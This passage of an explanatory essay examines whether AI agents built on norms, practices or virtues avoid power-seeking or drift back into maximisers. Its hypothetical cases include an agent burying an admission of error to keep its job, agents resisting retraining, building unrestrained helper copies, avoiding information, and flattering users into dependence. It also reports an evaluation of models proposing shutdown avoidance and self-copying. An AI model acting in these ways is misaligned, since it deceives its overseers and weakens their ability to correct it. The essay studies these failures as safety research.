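But the answer also depends on who the agent takes itself to be. Leibo and colleagues noted in 2024 that a short instruction can make a language model act like a righteous person or a psychopath. An agent that saw itself as a founder of empires would find many precedents for taking other people's dams. They also treat choosing by consequences as a learned practice, which people use where their culture considers it appropriate. An agent guided by appropriateness may therefore contain a maximiser and rely on its norms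 to limit when the maximiser is used.

Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory explains the known facts about norms more simply than theories that treat people as maximisers. This is weaker support than it sounds, because nearly any conduct continues some pattern, just as nearly any conduct maximises some utility function. They also conjecture, but have not shown, that groups of agents that work this way would keep their norms and that newcomers would pick them up.

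### Approval as a reward

In the theory, a sanction is information that makes some acts more likely and others less likely, rather than a reward for the agent to collect. But in the 2024 paper, Leibo and colleagues suggest building such an agent with software that could detect approval and disapproval in what users write, combine this with signs such as a user ending the conversation, and use the result as a reward in reinforcement learning. This training would still give the agent a quantity to increase, which is approval.

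The agent could also learn from the wrong people. In 2016 a group of users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post offensive messages. Leibo and colleagues recommend checking whether users are trustworthy guides to a norm, and holding back newly learned norms until they have passed safety tests.

The 2025 paper sets out four design principles: systems should know more about their setting, communities should be able to adapt the systems they use, the systems should keep learning, and several overlapping authorities should share control of them. The last principle is the most relevant to power-seeking. Leibo and colleagues expect some agents to seek power whatever anyone does, and suspect that it may be impossible to remove the motive from every agent. They prefer institutions that prevent any agent or coalition from gaining overwhelming power.

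So they don't offer appropriateness as a solution to power-seeking in a single agent. They rely mostly on external safeguards, like the courts that overruled the Greater London Council's bus fares. They ask what happens if AI systems become able to manipulate or ignore people's feedback, and answer that designers should make feedback decentralised and robust, so that attempts to manipulate it make it stronger. They don't describe a mechanism that would do this, and a town would need one most if its agent were very capable.

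The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield argues that AI agents need a "normative infrastructure", meaning shared institutions that settle which conduct a community accepts and that agents can consult and answer to.

### Promoting mathematics mathematically

In The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* (2026), Peli Grietzer argues that rational people don't have goals and that rational AIs shouldn't either. On this view, people align their actions to practices, such as mathematics, friendship or craft. A practice in this sense is a network of actions, dispositions, resources and standards for judging actions, in which doing well now tends to lead to doing well later.

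Grietzer's main example is mathematics, where, as the mathematician Terence Tao observed, good work tends to lead to more good work. An elegant proof gives other people ideas and sharpens their sense of what a good proof is. Mathematicians care about the future of their subject, and they normally serve it by doing mathematics well rather than by bribing journal editors. The essay's formula for this is "promote x x-ingly", so someone who cares about kindness promotes it kindly, and someone who cares about democracy promotes it democratically.

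The claim that rational people have no goals is too strong, since a mathematician may spend three years trying to prove one theorem. But that goal can be part of a practice, much as recharging was part of the Mars rover's aim of keeping its battery charged. The mathematician drops the goal if the theorem turns out to be false or dull.

Grietzer also gives a decision rule. For a quality x, such as honesty, the agent scores an action by adding two terms:

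score = value of the action's own x-ness + value of the expected x-ness of the agent's later actions

Both terms have upper limits, and the second term's limit is lower, say 3 compared with 10. Suppose the council asks the reservoir agent whether it made a serious forecasting error last month. It did, and if it says so plainly, the council will replace the agent.

| Answer | Honesty now | Later honesty | Score |
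|---|---|---|---|
| Admits the error plainly and loses its job | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Denies the error and keeps its job | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Admits it on page 40 of a report and keeps its job | 8 | 3 | 11 |

An agent that added up its honest answers over a lifetime would lie to keep its job. Grietzer's rule prevents the lie because it caps the value of later honesty at 3 points. But in this example the agent still puts the admission on page 40, where it is likely to be missed. The rule gives the agent a small reason to stay in its job, so it will choose a slightly less honest act whenever that would keep it there. Lowering the 3-point limit would weaken that reason, but the agent would then do less to cultivate its own honesty. The result also depends on how strictly the agent judges honesty. If it scored an admission on page 40 as 5, it would give the plain answer.

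### Why practices might suit a learning machine

The argument that acting this way is natural for AI rests on how training works. Training strengthens whatever an agent did when it succeeded. An agent that succeeds by honest means therefore becomes more honest as well as more successful, while one that promotes honesty by any available means gets practice at deception. Grietzer compares the second agent to a government that sets up a secret police to protect democracy and raises the force's budget whenever it reports finding a plotter. The police grow until they distort the government they were supposed to protect.

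A standard such as "do this honestly" can also apply to every part of an agent as much as to the whole, whereas a goal such as "more honesty in the world" gives a subroutine no guidance on how to behave.

For this to work, acting x-ingly has to be a good way of getting more x. Grietzer calls this the material efficacy condition and says it needs to hold only in ordinary circumstances. In unusual circumstances, something else may work better. If a billionaire promised to give mathematics 100 billion dollars if a famous mathematician did some long division by hand, the mathematician would help the subject most by doing the dull arithmetic.

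Training adds two further conditions. First, the agent must be able to build up what it needs through the practice itself. A young actor can start in a regional theatre and earn better parts by acting well, although they could instead try to become president of the United States first so that great directors would be eager to help. Second, the agent must be able to become more capable without losing a quality such as kindness. A kind engineering manager has plenty of ways to improve, even if the most effective manager may be ruthless.

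The case rests on arguments and examples, and there is no trained agent to test it on. Mathematics is also a favourable example, because a false proof usually fails when other people check it. Honesty works less well where lying is rewarded, as in an election with no fact-checkers. A more capable agent will also more often find shortcuts that work better than the practice, like the billionaire's offer. Grietzer concedes that the approach may not restrain an optimiser that is already almost godlike.

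The essay itself raises another difficulty, which is deciding what counts as part of a practice. A mathematician who picks up a pen is presumably doing mathematics, but it is less clear whether the bus ride to the office counts, or buying amphetamines, or, for an AI, stripping the Earth for computing power. Grietzer thinks practices have natural boundaries but that every practice needs outside support, such as money and buildings. An AI marriage counsellor on Mars might be devoted to supporting one couple and take the Earth apart to support them better.

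The proposed answer is that virtues have to govern all the other practices, so that agents pursue each of them carefully, kindly, honestly and so on. Devotion to a practice therefore doesn't make an agent safe by itself, and most of the restraint comes from the virtues. Audrey Tang and Caroline Green's proposals for AI also start from a quality of conduct. They draw on the ethics of care, in which an agent attends to the needs of the particular people who depend on it.

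### Do virtuous agents want power?

*Aligning to Virtues*, a forum post, argues for training an AI to have virtues rather than to pursue outcomes, follow rules or obey orders. An obedient AI is as dangerous as whoever gives it orders, and a virtue is more flexible than a rule. For example, someone who only follows a rule against lying can still mislead people with true statements, while an honest person tries to make sure others understand.

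In 2025 the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott asked whether instrumental convergence applies to agents driven by virtues. The answer seems to vary with the virtue. The reservoir agent needs no money or dams to give an honest account of last month's forecast. But compassion concerns how other people fare, and an agent with more resources can relieve more suffering. Justice might give the agent a reason to take control of the upstream dam if the other town were cheating its own farmers. In the discussion below *Aligning to Virtues*, its author accepts that anyone who loves a person will naturally try to achieve good outcomes for them, so some virtues give an agent goals.

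The strongest reply to MacDermott is that a virtue describes a policy but doesn't motivate it. Calling a shopkeeper honest summarises what the shopkeeper does without explaining why. One shopkeeper may give correct change because the customer is owed it, and another because an inspector might be watching. They behave alike as long as the second thinks an inspection is possible. The convergence argument concerns what drives an agent's choices, so if a planner with some distant goal produces the honest behaviour, calling the agent honest gives no protection once honesty stops serving that goal.

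This is a good reply to anyone who infers from an agent's record that it is safe. It is less effective against a design in which the agent uses the virtue to choose its actions. Grietzer's rule scores each action for honesty before the agent acts, and an agent like Leibo and colleagues' could ask what an honest keeper would say and then say it. In both designs, the idea of honesty helps to produce the behaviour as well as describe it. Whether training gives a network anything like this is a fact about the network, which engineers can't establish by calling its behaviour honest.

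Virtues may also make an agent harder to change. *Aligning to Virtues* presents this as an advantage because a virtuous AI would tend to keep its values when somebody tried to train it to do harm, so companies could release models that are difficult to misuse. But Bostrom includes keeping one's aims unchanged in his list of things that almost any agent would find useful. If the reservoir agent mistakenly thought honesty required it to tell the upstream town the council's negotiating position, its resistance to retraining would also make it harder for the council to correct that mistake.

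Grietzer would treat openness to correction as one of the virtues. The agent would try to be correctable now and to remain so, but would not deceive anyone now to make itself more correctable later. This seems the right way to aim for correctability, but it works only if openness to correction takes priority even when the agent is sure that its other virtues require something else.

Another objection in the same discussion is that an AI committed to playing fair would lose to a rival that did whatever it took to win. That is plausible where nobody punishes cheating, but a reputation for honesty is valuable where courts and customers do. How well a virtuous agent would do therefore depends partly on the institutions around it.

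### Unjust, conflicting and outdated norms

An agent that does what people in its role have always done will repeat their injustices. Leibo and colleagues accept that what a society finds appropriate may be wrong, and mention slavery, which many societies once considered normal. They also cite research by Linda Babcock and colleagues, who found that women are more likely than men to volunteer for necessary but unrewarding tasks, to be asked to do them, and to agree. An AI office assistant that learned from this pattern whom to ask to take the minutes would keep asking women.

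People can change a bad norm, but usually only together. Leibo and colleagues describe an experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues in which a whole group switched to a minority's convention once the minority exceeded about a quarter of the group. Some people also break a norm in public to weaken it, as Rosa Parks did. An agent built to follow precedent would be unlikely to start such a protest, and most councils would not want an agent managing their reservoir to start one.

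Copies of an agent could shift norms without anyone intending it. If 60 residents discuss water use on a town forum and 20 copies of an agent join in, the copies make up a quarter of the members and might lead the town to adopt a convention that began as a quirk of their training. The 2024 paper warns that AI systems which learn from one another's text could develop norms that drift away from human values.

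Norms can also conflict. In a drought, the reservoir agent may be unable both to honour its agreement with the farmers and to supply a hospital that runs short, as people would expect of anyone who controls water. Leibo and colleagues' theory predicts that the agent will continue whichever pattern the situation makes strongest. That may be a fair description of people, but it gives no reason to think the stronger pattern is better. The agent could still ask the council, but it would need an agreed rule for nights when it can't reach anyone.

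Other norms lose their purpose. Suppose the last farmer sells the farm to a solar power company, and the water released each Friday now runs to the sea. An agent that only continued the pattern would keep releasing water for years. Laws are easier to update than customs because a legal system includes rules for changing its rules, a point Leibo and colleagues take from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. An agreement with a review date gives the agent a set time to ask whether anyone still wants the water.

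### Flattery and dependence

The objection most relevant to power is that an agent could maintain a relationship by flattering the other person or making them unable to leave. An AI companion that aimed to keep its users might agree with everything they said and discourage them from seeing friends. It would be collecting relationships, as Ana would have been if she had talked Ben out of his job. Training an agent on approval would push it toward the same behavior, especially if it were penalized when users left the conversation.

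Role norms help somewhat here, because many human roles include standards against this. A good teacher prepares pupils to manage without the teacher, and a good couples' therapist hopes that the couple will stop coming. A developer who trained an AI companion on such standards would have to accept that some users would leave, which would be hard for a company that charges a monthly fee.

Dependence can also build up without flattery. Suppose the reservoir agent does its job so well that the council's engineers retire and nobody replaces them. After ten years, no one in the town can work the gates by hand. The council still has the right to switch the agent off but can no longer exercise it, so the agent has become very hard to remove. A norm against taking power would not rule this out, because the agent never took power or wanted to. The town would need a separate standard, such as requiring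 people to run the reservoir themselves for two days every month and the agent to report when they can't.

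## Whether such agents turn back into maximisers

Even if the council gets the agent it wants, one that settles for good enough, keeps its agreements and leaves other towns' dams alone, that agent may later revert to maximising. Reversion to maximising means that an agent designed not to maximise becomes, builds or behaves like a maximiser, and the risk of this is the main objection to every design described so far.

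Theorists have described three ways it could happen. The agent might rewrite itself or build a helper that tries harder. It might keep losing out through inconsistent choices until it made them consistent. Or it might reflect on its many norms, decide that they all serve one principle, and pursue that. (Pressure from training and markets could add to any of these.)

### Why a satisficer might rewrite itself

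Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that an agent that settles for good enough has an easy way of getting there:

1. An agent that maximises some measure does at least as well on it, on average, as an agent that only satisfices.
2. So if a satisficer has a plan that meets its threshold, it could turn itself into a maximiser, leave the maximiser to carry out that plan or a better one, and still meet the threshold.
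3. For an agent that can rewrite its own program, this may be easier than carrying out a complicated plan as it is.

Suppose the reservoir agent accepts any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of keeping the reservoir inside the band for a year, and the upstream town is careful enough for such plans to exist. The agent could spend weeks working out a schedule for the gates. Or it could change one line of its program, from "accept the first plan that reaches 95 per cent" to "find the best plan", and leave the schedule to the new version. Both plans meet the threshold, and the second takes less work.

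This allows the agent to become a maximiser but doesn't motivate it to. An agent that takes the first acceptable plan it finds will rewrite itself as a maximiser only if it finds that plan before any other acceptable one.

A reader of Armstrong's post gave an example in which a satisficer has a motive to become a maximiser. Sally needs an expected total of 9 paperclips and goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she refuses. As a satisficer she has to accept the 9, because it meets her threshold, so her expected total before the toss is only ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5. A maximiser would hold out for the 10, which gives an expected total of ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Sally therefore has to rewrite herself as a maximiser before the toss to reach her threshold.

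She has this problem only because she judges each choice separately. If she could choose a whole strategy in advance and stick to it, she would plan to refuse the 9 and wouldn't need to rewrite anything. Armstrong concluded that such a satisficer would still behave like a maximiser in many situations. This is true of Sally because 9 is the best average anyone could get on the show. With a threshold of 8.5, she could accept the 9 and stay as she is. The pressure to maximise depends on how close the threshold is to the best possible result, so a council that demands near-certainty is asking for something close to a maximiser.

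A designer might try to steady the agent by requiring its expected score to stay above the threshold from then on. Someone in the same discussion pointed out that the agent could meet this requirement by avoiding new information. If the reservoir agent estimates a 96 per cent chance of a good year and then stops reading its gauges, bad readings can't lower its estimate.

Armstrong also assumes that the agent has a single measure to hand over to the maximiser. *Why do we assume that any AGI can meaningfully be described*, another forum discussion, asks what it would even mean for the United States to turn itself into a maximiser. The city bus board in the earlier example had limits on fares and waiting times but no rule for trading one against the other.

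One reply to Armstrong's critics suggests getting round this by working out the margin by which the agent meets each standard and maximising the smallest margin. The board's fare was 5 pence below its limit and its peak wait was 1 minute below. In pence and minutes, the smallest margin is 1, so a maximiser would work on the waits. If fares are counted in pounds instead, the smallest margin is 0.05, so it would work on the fares. The choice of units therefore sets an exchange rate between fares and waits that nobody on the board agreed to. Still, any plan that keeps the smallest margin above zero meets every standard, whatever the units, so the board would have no reason to refuse the handover unless one of its standards concerned how it makes decisions.

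### Building a helper that tries harder

An agent can get the benefits of a maximiser without changing itself. One critic of Pihlakas's homeostatic agents imagined an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and is also lazy, meaning that every thought and action counts slightly against it. It won't build a fortress around the bin to prevent an unlikely theft, but it can rent a server and copy its program there without the lines that make it lazy.

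Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent gains 1 point for each percentage point of certainty and loses 0.1 points for each hour of its own work. The fortress takes 1,000 hours to build and raises the chance of keeping 100 paperclips from 99 to 99.9 per cent. If the agent built it, it would gain 0.9 points and lose 100. If it instead spent two hours making a copy that then built the fortress, it would lose only 0.2 points, for a net gain of 0.7.

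*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same argument about a lazy person who sees a chance to create a hard-working servant. It adds that the person need not dislike work, because someone who does whatever gets the job done and then stops might find building a harder-working mind about as easy as any other method.

Pihlakas accepted that something like this could happen, and described homeostasis as necessary for a safe agent but not sufficient. Pihlakas's best reply was to dispute that the agent loses nothing by making the copy, because it remains responsible for what its helper does. In the example, if the helper's 1,000 hours counted as the agent's own, the agent would lose 100.2 points by following the plan and would drop it. However, the homeostatic formula doesn't make an agent count a helper's work or wrongdoing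 as its own, so the designer has to add that.

Pihlakas also argued that a well-built helper would recognise diminishing returns, stop work on the wall and turn to other objectives. That is true of a well-built helper, but the critic's agent deliberately builds a helper without that restraint. Having many objectives doesn't prevent this because, as the critic had already noted, the agent can attend to its other needs while the helper works on the fortress. But an agent with many objectives would object if the fortress damaged something else it cared about. For example, a reservoir agent that valued good relations with the upstream town would not build a helper that it expected to seize the dam, though it might build one that bought up every spare pump in the county.

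Another reply was that the customer may only want 100 paperclips made, in which case the agent needn't guard them forever. This helps with tasks that end, but the town wants its water level kept in the band every year, so its agent never finishes guarding it.

### Reasons not to hand over control

Handing a task to a more capable maximiser is risky for the agent as well. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI has the same reasons to fear a stronger AI that people have. The successor may not share its aims, and may have reason to remove its maker whatever those aims are. For example, if a paperclip-making AI values only the paperclips it makes itself, and copies that objective into a better AI, it has created a stronger competitor for steel. Salib expects that an AI will hold off improving itself if it understands this danger and doesn't yet know how to align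 a successor. On this argument, an AI that modifies its own code faces the same difficulties.

This would restrain some agents more than others. Salib's paperclip makers come into conflict because each can succeed while the other fails. The reservoir has only one water level, so if the helper keeps it in the band, its maker has succeeded too. The helper might lock the original agent out of the controls, but an agent that cares only about the level has no reason to prevent that if the helper is better at the job. An agent can also become a maximiser without becoming more capable. The lazy agent's copy has the same target and the same program minus a few lines, so it is less of an unknown than a new and cleverer system. Salib's argument is therefore a reason for caution about powerful successors, but it applies only weakly to the handover that threatens a maintaining agent.

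*Not all non maximisers become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2017) describes an agent that tries to keep its expected score between a lower and an upper bound, which gives it a reason not to become a maximiser. Suppose the agent sees two random numbers between 0 and 1, and its score is whichever one it picks. If the bounds are just below and just above ½, the agent can stay within them by picking at random, which gives an average of ½. A maximiser would always pick the higher number and average ⅔, so if the agent became one, its expected score would exceed the upper bound.

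Armstrong didn't present the design as directly useful, and it offers limited protection. If the bounds were just below and just above ⅔, maximising would be the right policy. When the agent faces no uncertainty, it can also turn itself into a maximiser of a different score that is 1 inside the bounds and 0 outside. And because the bounds apply to an average, the agent can mix policies. If the target were 7/12, halfway between ½ and ⅔, it could toss a coin and turn itself into a maximiser if it landed heads.

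The agent may also have reason to avoid information. Suppose its program always picks the higher of two numbers when it can see both, and it can't change its program. Then it will hit a target of ½ only by not looking at them.

### Money pumps

Another argument is that an agent must behave like a maximiser to avoid losing money for nothing. Suppose an agent hiring a contractor to service the reservoir's pumps prefers Ash to Birch, Birch to Cole and Cole to Ash, and will pay £10 to switch to a contractor it prefers. It starts with Ash and £1,000, then switches to Cole, to Birch and back to Ash, paying £10 each time. It now has the contractor it started with and £970, and after 33 such rounds it will have only £10 left.

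Philosophers call this a money pump. Gustafsson (2022) uses pumps of this kind to defend each of the conditions that von Neumann and Morgenstern put on preferences. In AI safety, the argument usually goes one step further. Adam Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Unless an agent maximises expected utility, someone can offer it a series of trades that leaves it certain to lose something it values.
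2. A sufficiently sophisticated AI is unlikely to accept such a series, because that would get in the way of acting competently.

Bales rejects an argument that a sufficiently sophisticated AI is likely to maximise expected utility. People often support the argument's first premise by citing mathematical theorems, but Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) examines those theorems and finds that none of them proves the premise.

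| Theorem or argument | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern; Savage; Bolker and Jeffrey | An agent whose preferences meet certain conditions ranks options as if by expected utility | Whether an agent that breaks the conditions loses anything |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | What the agent's preferences must be like |
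| Complete class theorem | If no other policy does better in some circumstances and at least as well in the rest, a policy maximises expected utility | Whether the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, which the theorem assumes |

The contractor example shows that preferences shouldn't be circular. But a maintaining agent is more likely to violate completeness, which requires that it can compare any two options.

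Someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with an extra £1. Thornley calls this a "preferential gap". It differs from being indifferent between two jars of ten £1 coins, where adding a coin to one jar would make the person choose it. An agent that looks after several relationships, with no rate of exchange between them, would probably have many preferential gaps.

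Someone might be able to exploit a gap in an agent's preferences. Suppose the reservoir agent has no preference between a footbridge kit for the farmers and any stock of flood barriers worth between £3,000 and £6,000. It owns £5,000 worth of barriers. A dealer offers the kit for them, and the agent might as well accept. The dealer then offers £4,900 worth of barriers for the kit, and again the agent might as well accept. If it accepts both trades, it loses £100 worth of barriers and gains nothing. After 20 such rounds it would have £3,000 worth left, and the losses would stop there because it prefers the kit to any stock worth less.

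The agent can avoid all of this by following Thornley's proposed rule that it never choose an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. Having given up £5,000 worth of barriers, it refuses £4,900 worth and keeps the kit. The rule doesn't make it act against its preferences, since it had no preference between the kit and the smaller stock. Thornley shows that this works in general if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from the later trades to the earlier ones. An agent that didn't know what was coming might still lose out, but so might a maximiser that knew equally little. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that Petersen has since formalised a rule of this kind.

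One objection is that the rule gradually completes the agent's preferences in practice. An agent that always keeps the kit when offered £4,900 worth of barriers seems to prefer the kit, and after enough trades its preferences might look complete. But its choice depends on what it owned before. If it had started with the kit and never owned any barriers, it could accept the £4,900 worth, so no fixed ranking of the two options describes its behaviour.

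Gustafsson's book, *Money-Pump Arguments*, also argues against escaping a pump by making a plan and sticking to it, and offers versions of the pump that work on agents with foresight. But the book is about what rationality requires, which bears less on machines than it might seem to, because an engineer can program an agent to remember what it has turned down whether or not philosophers would call that agent rational. Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity also all assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent whose preferences have gaps.

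### Firm constraints and consistency

An agent with an absolute prohibition fails a different condition. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) describes an agent that puts its duties before everything else but rounds small expected breaches down to zero, so that it can act when a breach is very unlikely. In the paper's example, Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is pointing a revolver at Amber, and exactly one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, firing kills her, but not firing leads to many other deaths. If an empty chamber is next, firing only frightens her.

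Suppose 200 people will die if the next chamber is loaded and Ronnie doesn't fire. If he knew it was loaded, his duty not to kill would still forbid him to fire at Amber. If he knew it was empty, he would have no reason to frighten her. So he shouldn't fire in either case. But he doesn't know which it is, and his duty treats a 1 per cent risk of killing as zero, so he may compare expected deaths. Not firing means 0.01 × 200 = 2 expected deaths, and firing means 0.01, so he should fire. No maximiser of expected utility would choose this way, because an option that is better in every case is also better on average.

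Barrington argues that such agents needn't behave irrationally and that their surroundings won't push them into becoming maximisers. The example does reveal a real defect, though. If Ronnie could look into the chamber first, he would never fire, and the expected number of deaths would rise from 0.01 to 2. By his own ranking of results, he does better not to look, just as the reservoir agent with a 1 per cent risk threshold had a reason not to inspect its gate. But this isn't a certain loss that anyone could extract from the agent repeatedly.

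Even if the coherence argument worked and every capable agent had to maximise some utility function, we could infer little about an agent's behaviour from its coherence alone, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out. The function that scored only this Friday's agreement with the farmers is coherent, and it gave the agent no use for the upstream dam. To show that coherent agents would seek power, the argument would also need to show that they care about the distant future.

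### From many norms to one principle

An agent might also turn back into a maximiser by reasoning about its own values. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* describes how an agent could learn to treat its existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Ngo considers this the most plausible way for an advanced AI to end up with broad, misaligned goals that give it a reason to take over.

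Suppose the reservoir agent has learned what to do in 100 kinds of situation. It releases water on Fridays, warns the farmers in July, reports leaks, and supplies the hospital first in a drought. It then notices that one principle, "prevent harm from water shortages", gives the same answer in 97 of the 100. It could treat the principle as a rough summary and keep the three exceptions. Or it could decide that the principle was the purpose of its norms and drop the exceptions as mistakes, which may well include the norm against breaking into other towns' systems. It would then become a different agent, because the principle also applies to things its norms never covered, such as who runs the upstream dam.

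When its norms conflict, an agent has a reason to look for a principle that resolves the conflict. If the Friday release would leave the hospital short, the agent can't decide what to do from a list of norms, but it can from the principle "prevent harm". People often manage without such a principle by following whichever consideration seems stronger at the time or by asking someone. A more capable agent might be less willing to leave conflicts unsettled, though it has less need to settle them alone if it can take them to the council.

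*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* gives a related reason why such agents might turn back into maximisers. It argues that pushing the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable structure for a planner than pushing only a little and not building anything else that pushes harder. It presents this as a lesson from past research on the problem and doesn't prove it. The comparison is also uneven, because a limited target isn't complicated in itself. "Hold the level at 70 per cent" is no more complicated than "raise the level", and a thermostat is about as simple as a regulator can be. The complexity comes from the extra conditions against excessive effort and against building helpers that push harder, which an agent that favours simplicity would tend to drop.

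There is some reason to think, however, that many separate values can last. *Morality seems like the domain where humans have the strongest instinct*, a comment on Ngo's post, suggests that people's urge to systematise their values may have come from science. On this account, modern educated Westerners learned to look for general laws in nature, and then did the same with morality. If so, the urge is a habit of one culture rather than something every intelligent mind must have, though a language model trained on a lot of Western moral philosophy could still have picked it up.

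Human values may also be hard to extract. *Ah Motiva 2* (2025), a blog essay, argues that no single concept, plan or part of the brain makes up a human value. A friendship may consist of jokes, memories and a Sunday phone call, with no separate item called "friendship" to maximise. Someone who meets an old friend after many years may feel a warmth that soon fades, because the habits that made up the friendship have gone. The essay leaves open whether a more neatly designed mind would keep its values in one place. An engineer who stores an agent's norms as a tidy list so that people can inspect them may also make them easier for the agent to summarise.

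English law shows that people can derive a general principle from their norms and still limit its use. Before 1932, judges recognised a duty to take care in various separate situations. That year, in a case about a woman who fell ill after finding a snail in her ginger beer, Lord Atkin combined these into one principle, that people must take reasonable care not to injure anyone their acts are likely to affect. Later judges didn't apply it to every foreseeable harm and were especially reluctant to extend it to purely financial losses. By the 1990s they preferred to proceed step by step from established cases. They treated the old cases as evidence against the principle as well as for it. The comparison with AI agents is limited, though, because appeal courts and Parliament can overrule judges, while an agent that reflects by itself has nobody to correct it.

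Systematising norms doesn't always produce a goal, either. The reservoir agent might decide that its 100 answers all amount to "do what an honest and careful keeper would do". This principle is simpler and broader than the list, but it describes conduct rather than a state of the world to bring about. Ngo's route leads to maximising only if the agent arrives at a principle about outcomes, such as "prevent harm from water shortages".

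### A norm about helpers and self-change

Designers could try to close these routes with a further norm. *Why do we assume that any AGI can meaningfully be described* lists three exceptions to the claim that an AI would do better by turning itself into a maximiser. The AI might have a goal of not being one, it might have a goal of not modifying itself, or it might expect other powerful agents to treat it better if it stayed as it was. The last gives only a prudential reason, which would lapse once nobody could tell how the agent made its decisions. The other two suggest something like this:

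*The agent doesn't change how it chooses, and doesn't get anyone else to do what it may not do itself, unless the council has agreed.*

The second clause is necessary because a prohibition on the agent's own conduct doesn't necessarily extend to its helpers. An agent that will not break into the dam itself might build a helper that will, just as someone who hates picking up spiders may happily ask a friend to do it. Most people think we are also responsible for what we get others to do. A person who sends a robot to burgle a neighbour is a bad neighbour, even if they never enter the house themselves.

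The norm should allow maximisers that work within the same limits as the agent. A program that finds the shortest route for a lorry full of sandbags is a small maximiser, and the agent would be worse at its job without it. The norm's wording still leaves gaps. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, note that an agent can change itself indirectly, by influencing its operator or exploiting a bug, as well as by editing its code. The reservoir agent, for example, might persuade an engineer that its threshold was slowing it down. Earlier work had proved that the option to self-modify doesn't harm a perfectly rational agent, but Tětek and colleagues show that it can harm agents with limited rationality. An agent that means to keep its norms could change itself for the worse by mistake, which is a reason to require the council's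 agreement even for changes the agent believes are harmless.

The norm, if the agent keeps it, directly prevents Armstrong's rewrite and the lazy agent's copy. Money pumps need a different remedy, the rule about options already turned down, which the council can install at the start. The norm also helps somewhat with money pumps, because an agent that noticed it was losing money would have to report the problem instead of rewriting its own preferences.

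The norm is weaker against reflection. An agent that edits its code knows that it is changing something, but one that comes to see its duties as cases of a broader principle may think it has only understood them better. It could also reinterpret the norm. If the point of the norm is to prevent harm, and a helper without limits would prevent more harm, the agent might conclude that the norm permits the helper. To guard against this, the council would also have to reserve changes of interpretation to itself, and the agent would have to recognise when it was making one.

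Much also depends on whether the agent honours the norm (follows it itself) or promotes it (tries to minimise breaches by anyone). Suppose five other towns are about to hand their reservoirs to maximisers, and the agent could stop them all by building one maximiser to take over their systems. An agent that promotes the norm builds it, because one breach is fewer than five, while an agent that honours the norm refuses and warns its council about the other towns. An agent that tries to minimise its own breaches over its lifetime is also dangerous, because it has a reason to guard its program against the council's engineers, who might change it so that it breaks the norm later. Only an agent that applies the norm just to its present act has no reason to resist correction.

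A norm about present acts can still affect the future. If it forbids building any helper that lacks the norm, each helper will also refuse to build one that lacks it, and so on, without any agent having to plan more than one step ahead. But copying errors could cause the norm to be lost. If each agent passes it on correctly 99 times out of 100, the norm has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 generations. The council could improve those odds by inspecting every new helper before it starts work, provided that the agent may not build helpers faster than people can inspect them.

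## What training and today's language models show

Engineers could write the reservoir agent's norms into its program, but developers train language models, and a model may or may not learn a particular norm in training. The most direct way to find out whether it has is to give it a task that the norm obstructs.

### Learning from people and learning from success

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text written by people. Much of this text shows people keeping norms, as when a clerk returns a form because a signature is missing or an engineer admits a mistake. To predict such text well, a model has to learn what people in a given role usually do. The text also contains fraud, bluffing and novels about rogue machines, so the model learns those patterns too. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and on people's preferences between answers,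 which makes honest and helpful patterns more likely.

Reinforcement learning on task success usually comes next, with a program that checks each result and gives the reward. Suppose the reservoir agent practises on 100 tasks, of which it can finish 80 within the rules and 20 only by breaking a rule. If the program checks only results, an agent that keeps the rules scores 80 and an agent that breaks them when necessary scores 100, so training favours the second.

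A penalty for breaches helps only if the checker catches enough of them. Suppose a finished task earns 1 point and a caught breach loses 4. If the checker catches one breach in ten, breaking the rule still earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 points on average. That average falls to zero only when the checker catches one in five. The designer could instead give the agent a full point for reporting that it can't finish the task within the rules, which would earn more than breaking them even if the checker catches only one breach in ten.

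Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. In 2025 Yufei He and colleagues published InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks that tests whether a model's answers include steps such as avoiding shutdown, copying itself or hiding unwanted behaviour. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used these tasks to test versions of OLMo-3, a small open model, saved at successive stages of training. Such steps appeared in 25 per cent of answers after training on examples and 38 per cent after training on preferences. The rate reached 46 per cent early in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, then fell to 12 per cent by the end.

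That counts against the view that more reinforcement learning means more power-seeking. But the test scores only what a model writes, and the model had no tools to act with. The two AI judges also agreed on only 55 per cent of the answers at the peak. And maths problems seldom include rules that a model could get round, so training on them may never have rewarded breaking a rule.

### Learned optimisation

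Before language models became agents, some researchers worried that training could produce a maximiser that nobody had designed. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimiser in this sense, because it searches for network settings that score well, but the network it finds need not be an optimiser. Similarly, a designer may search for a bottle cap shape that keeps water in, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything.

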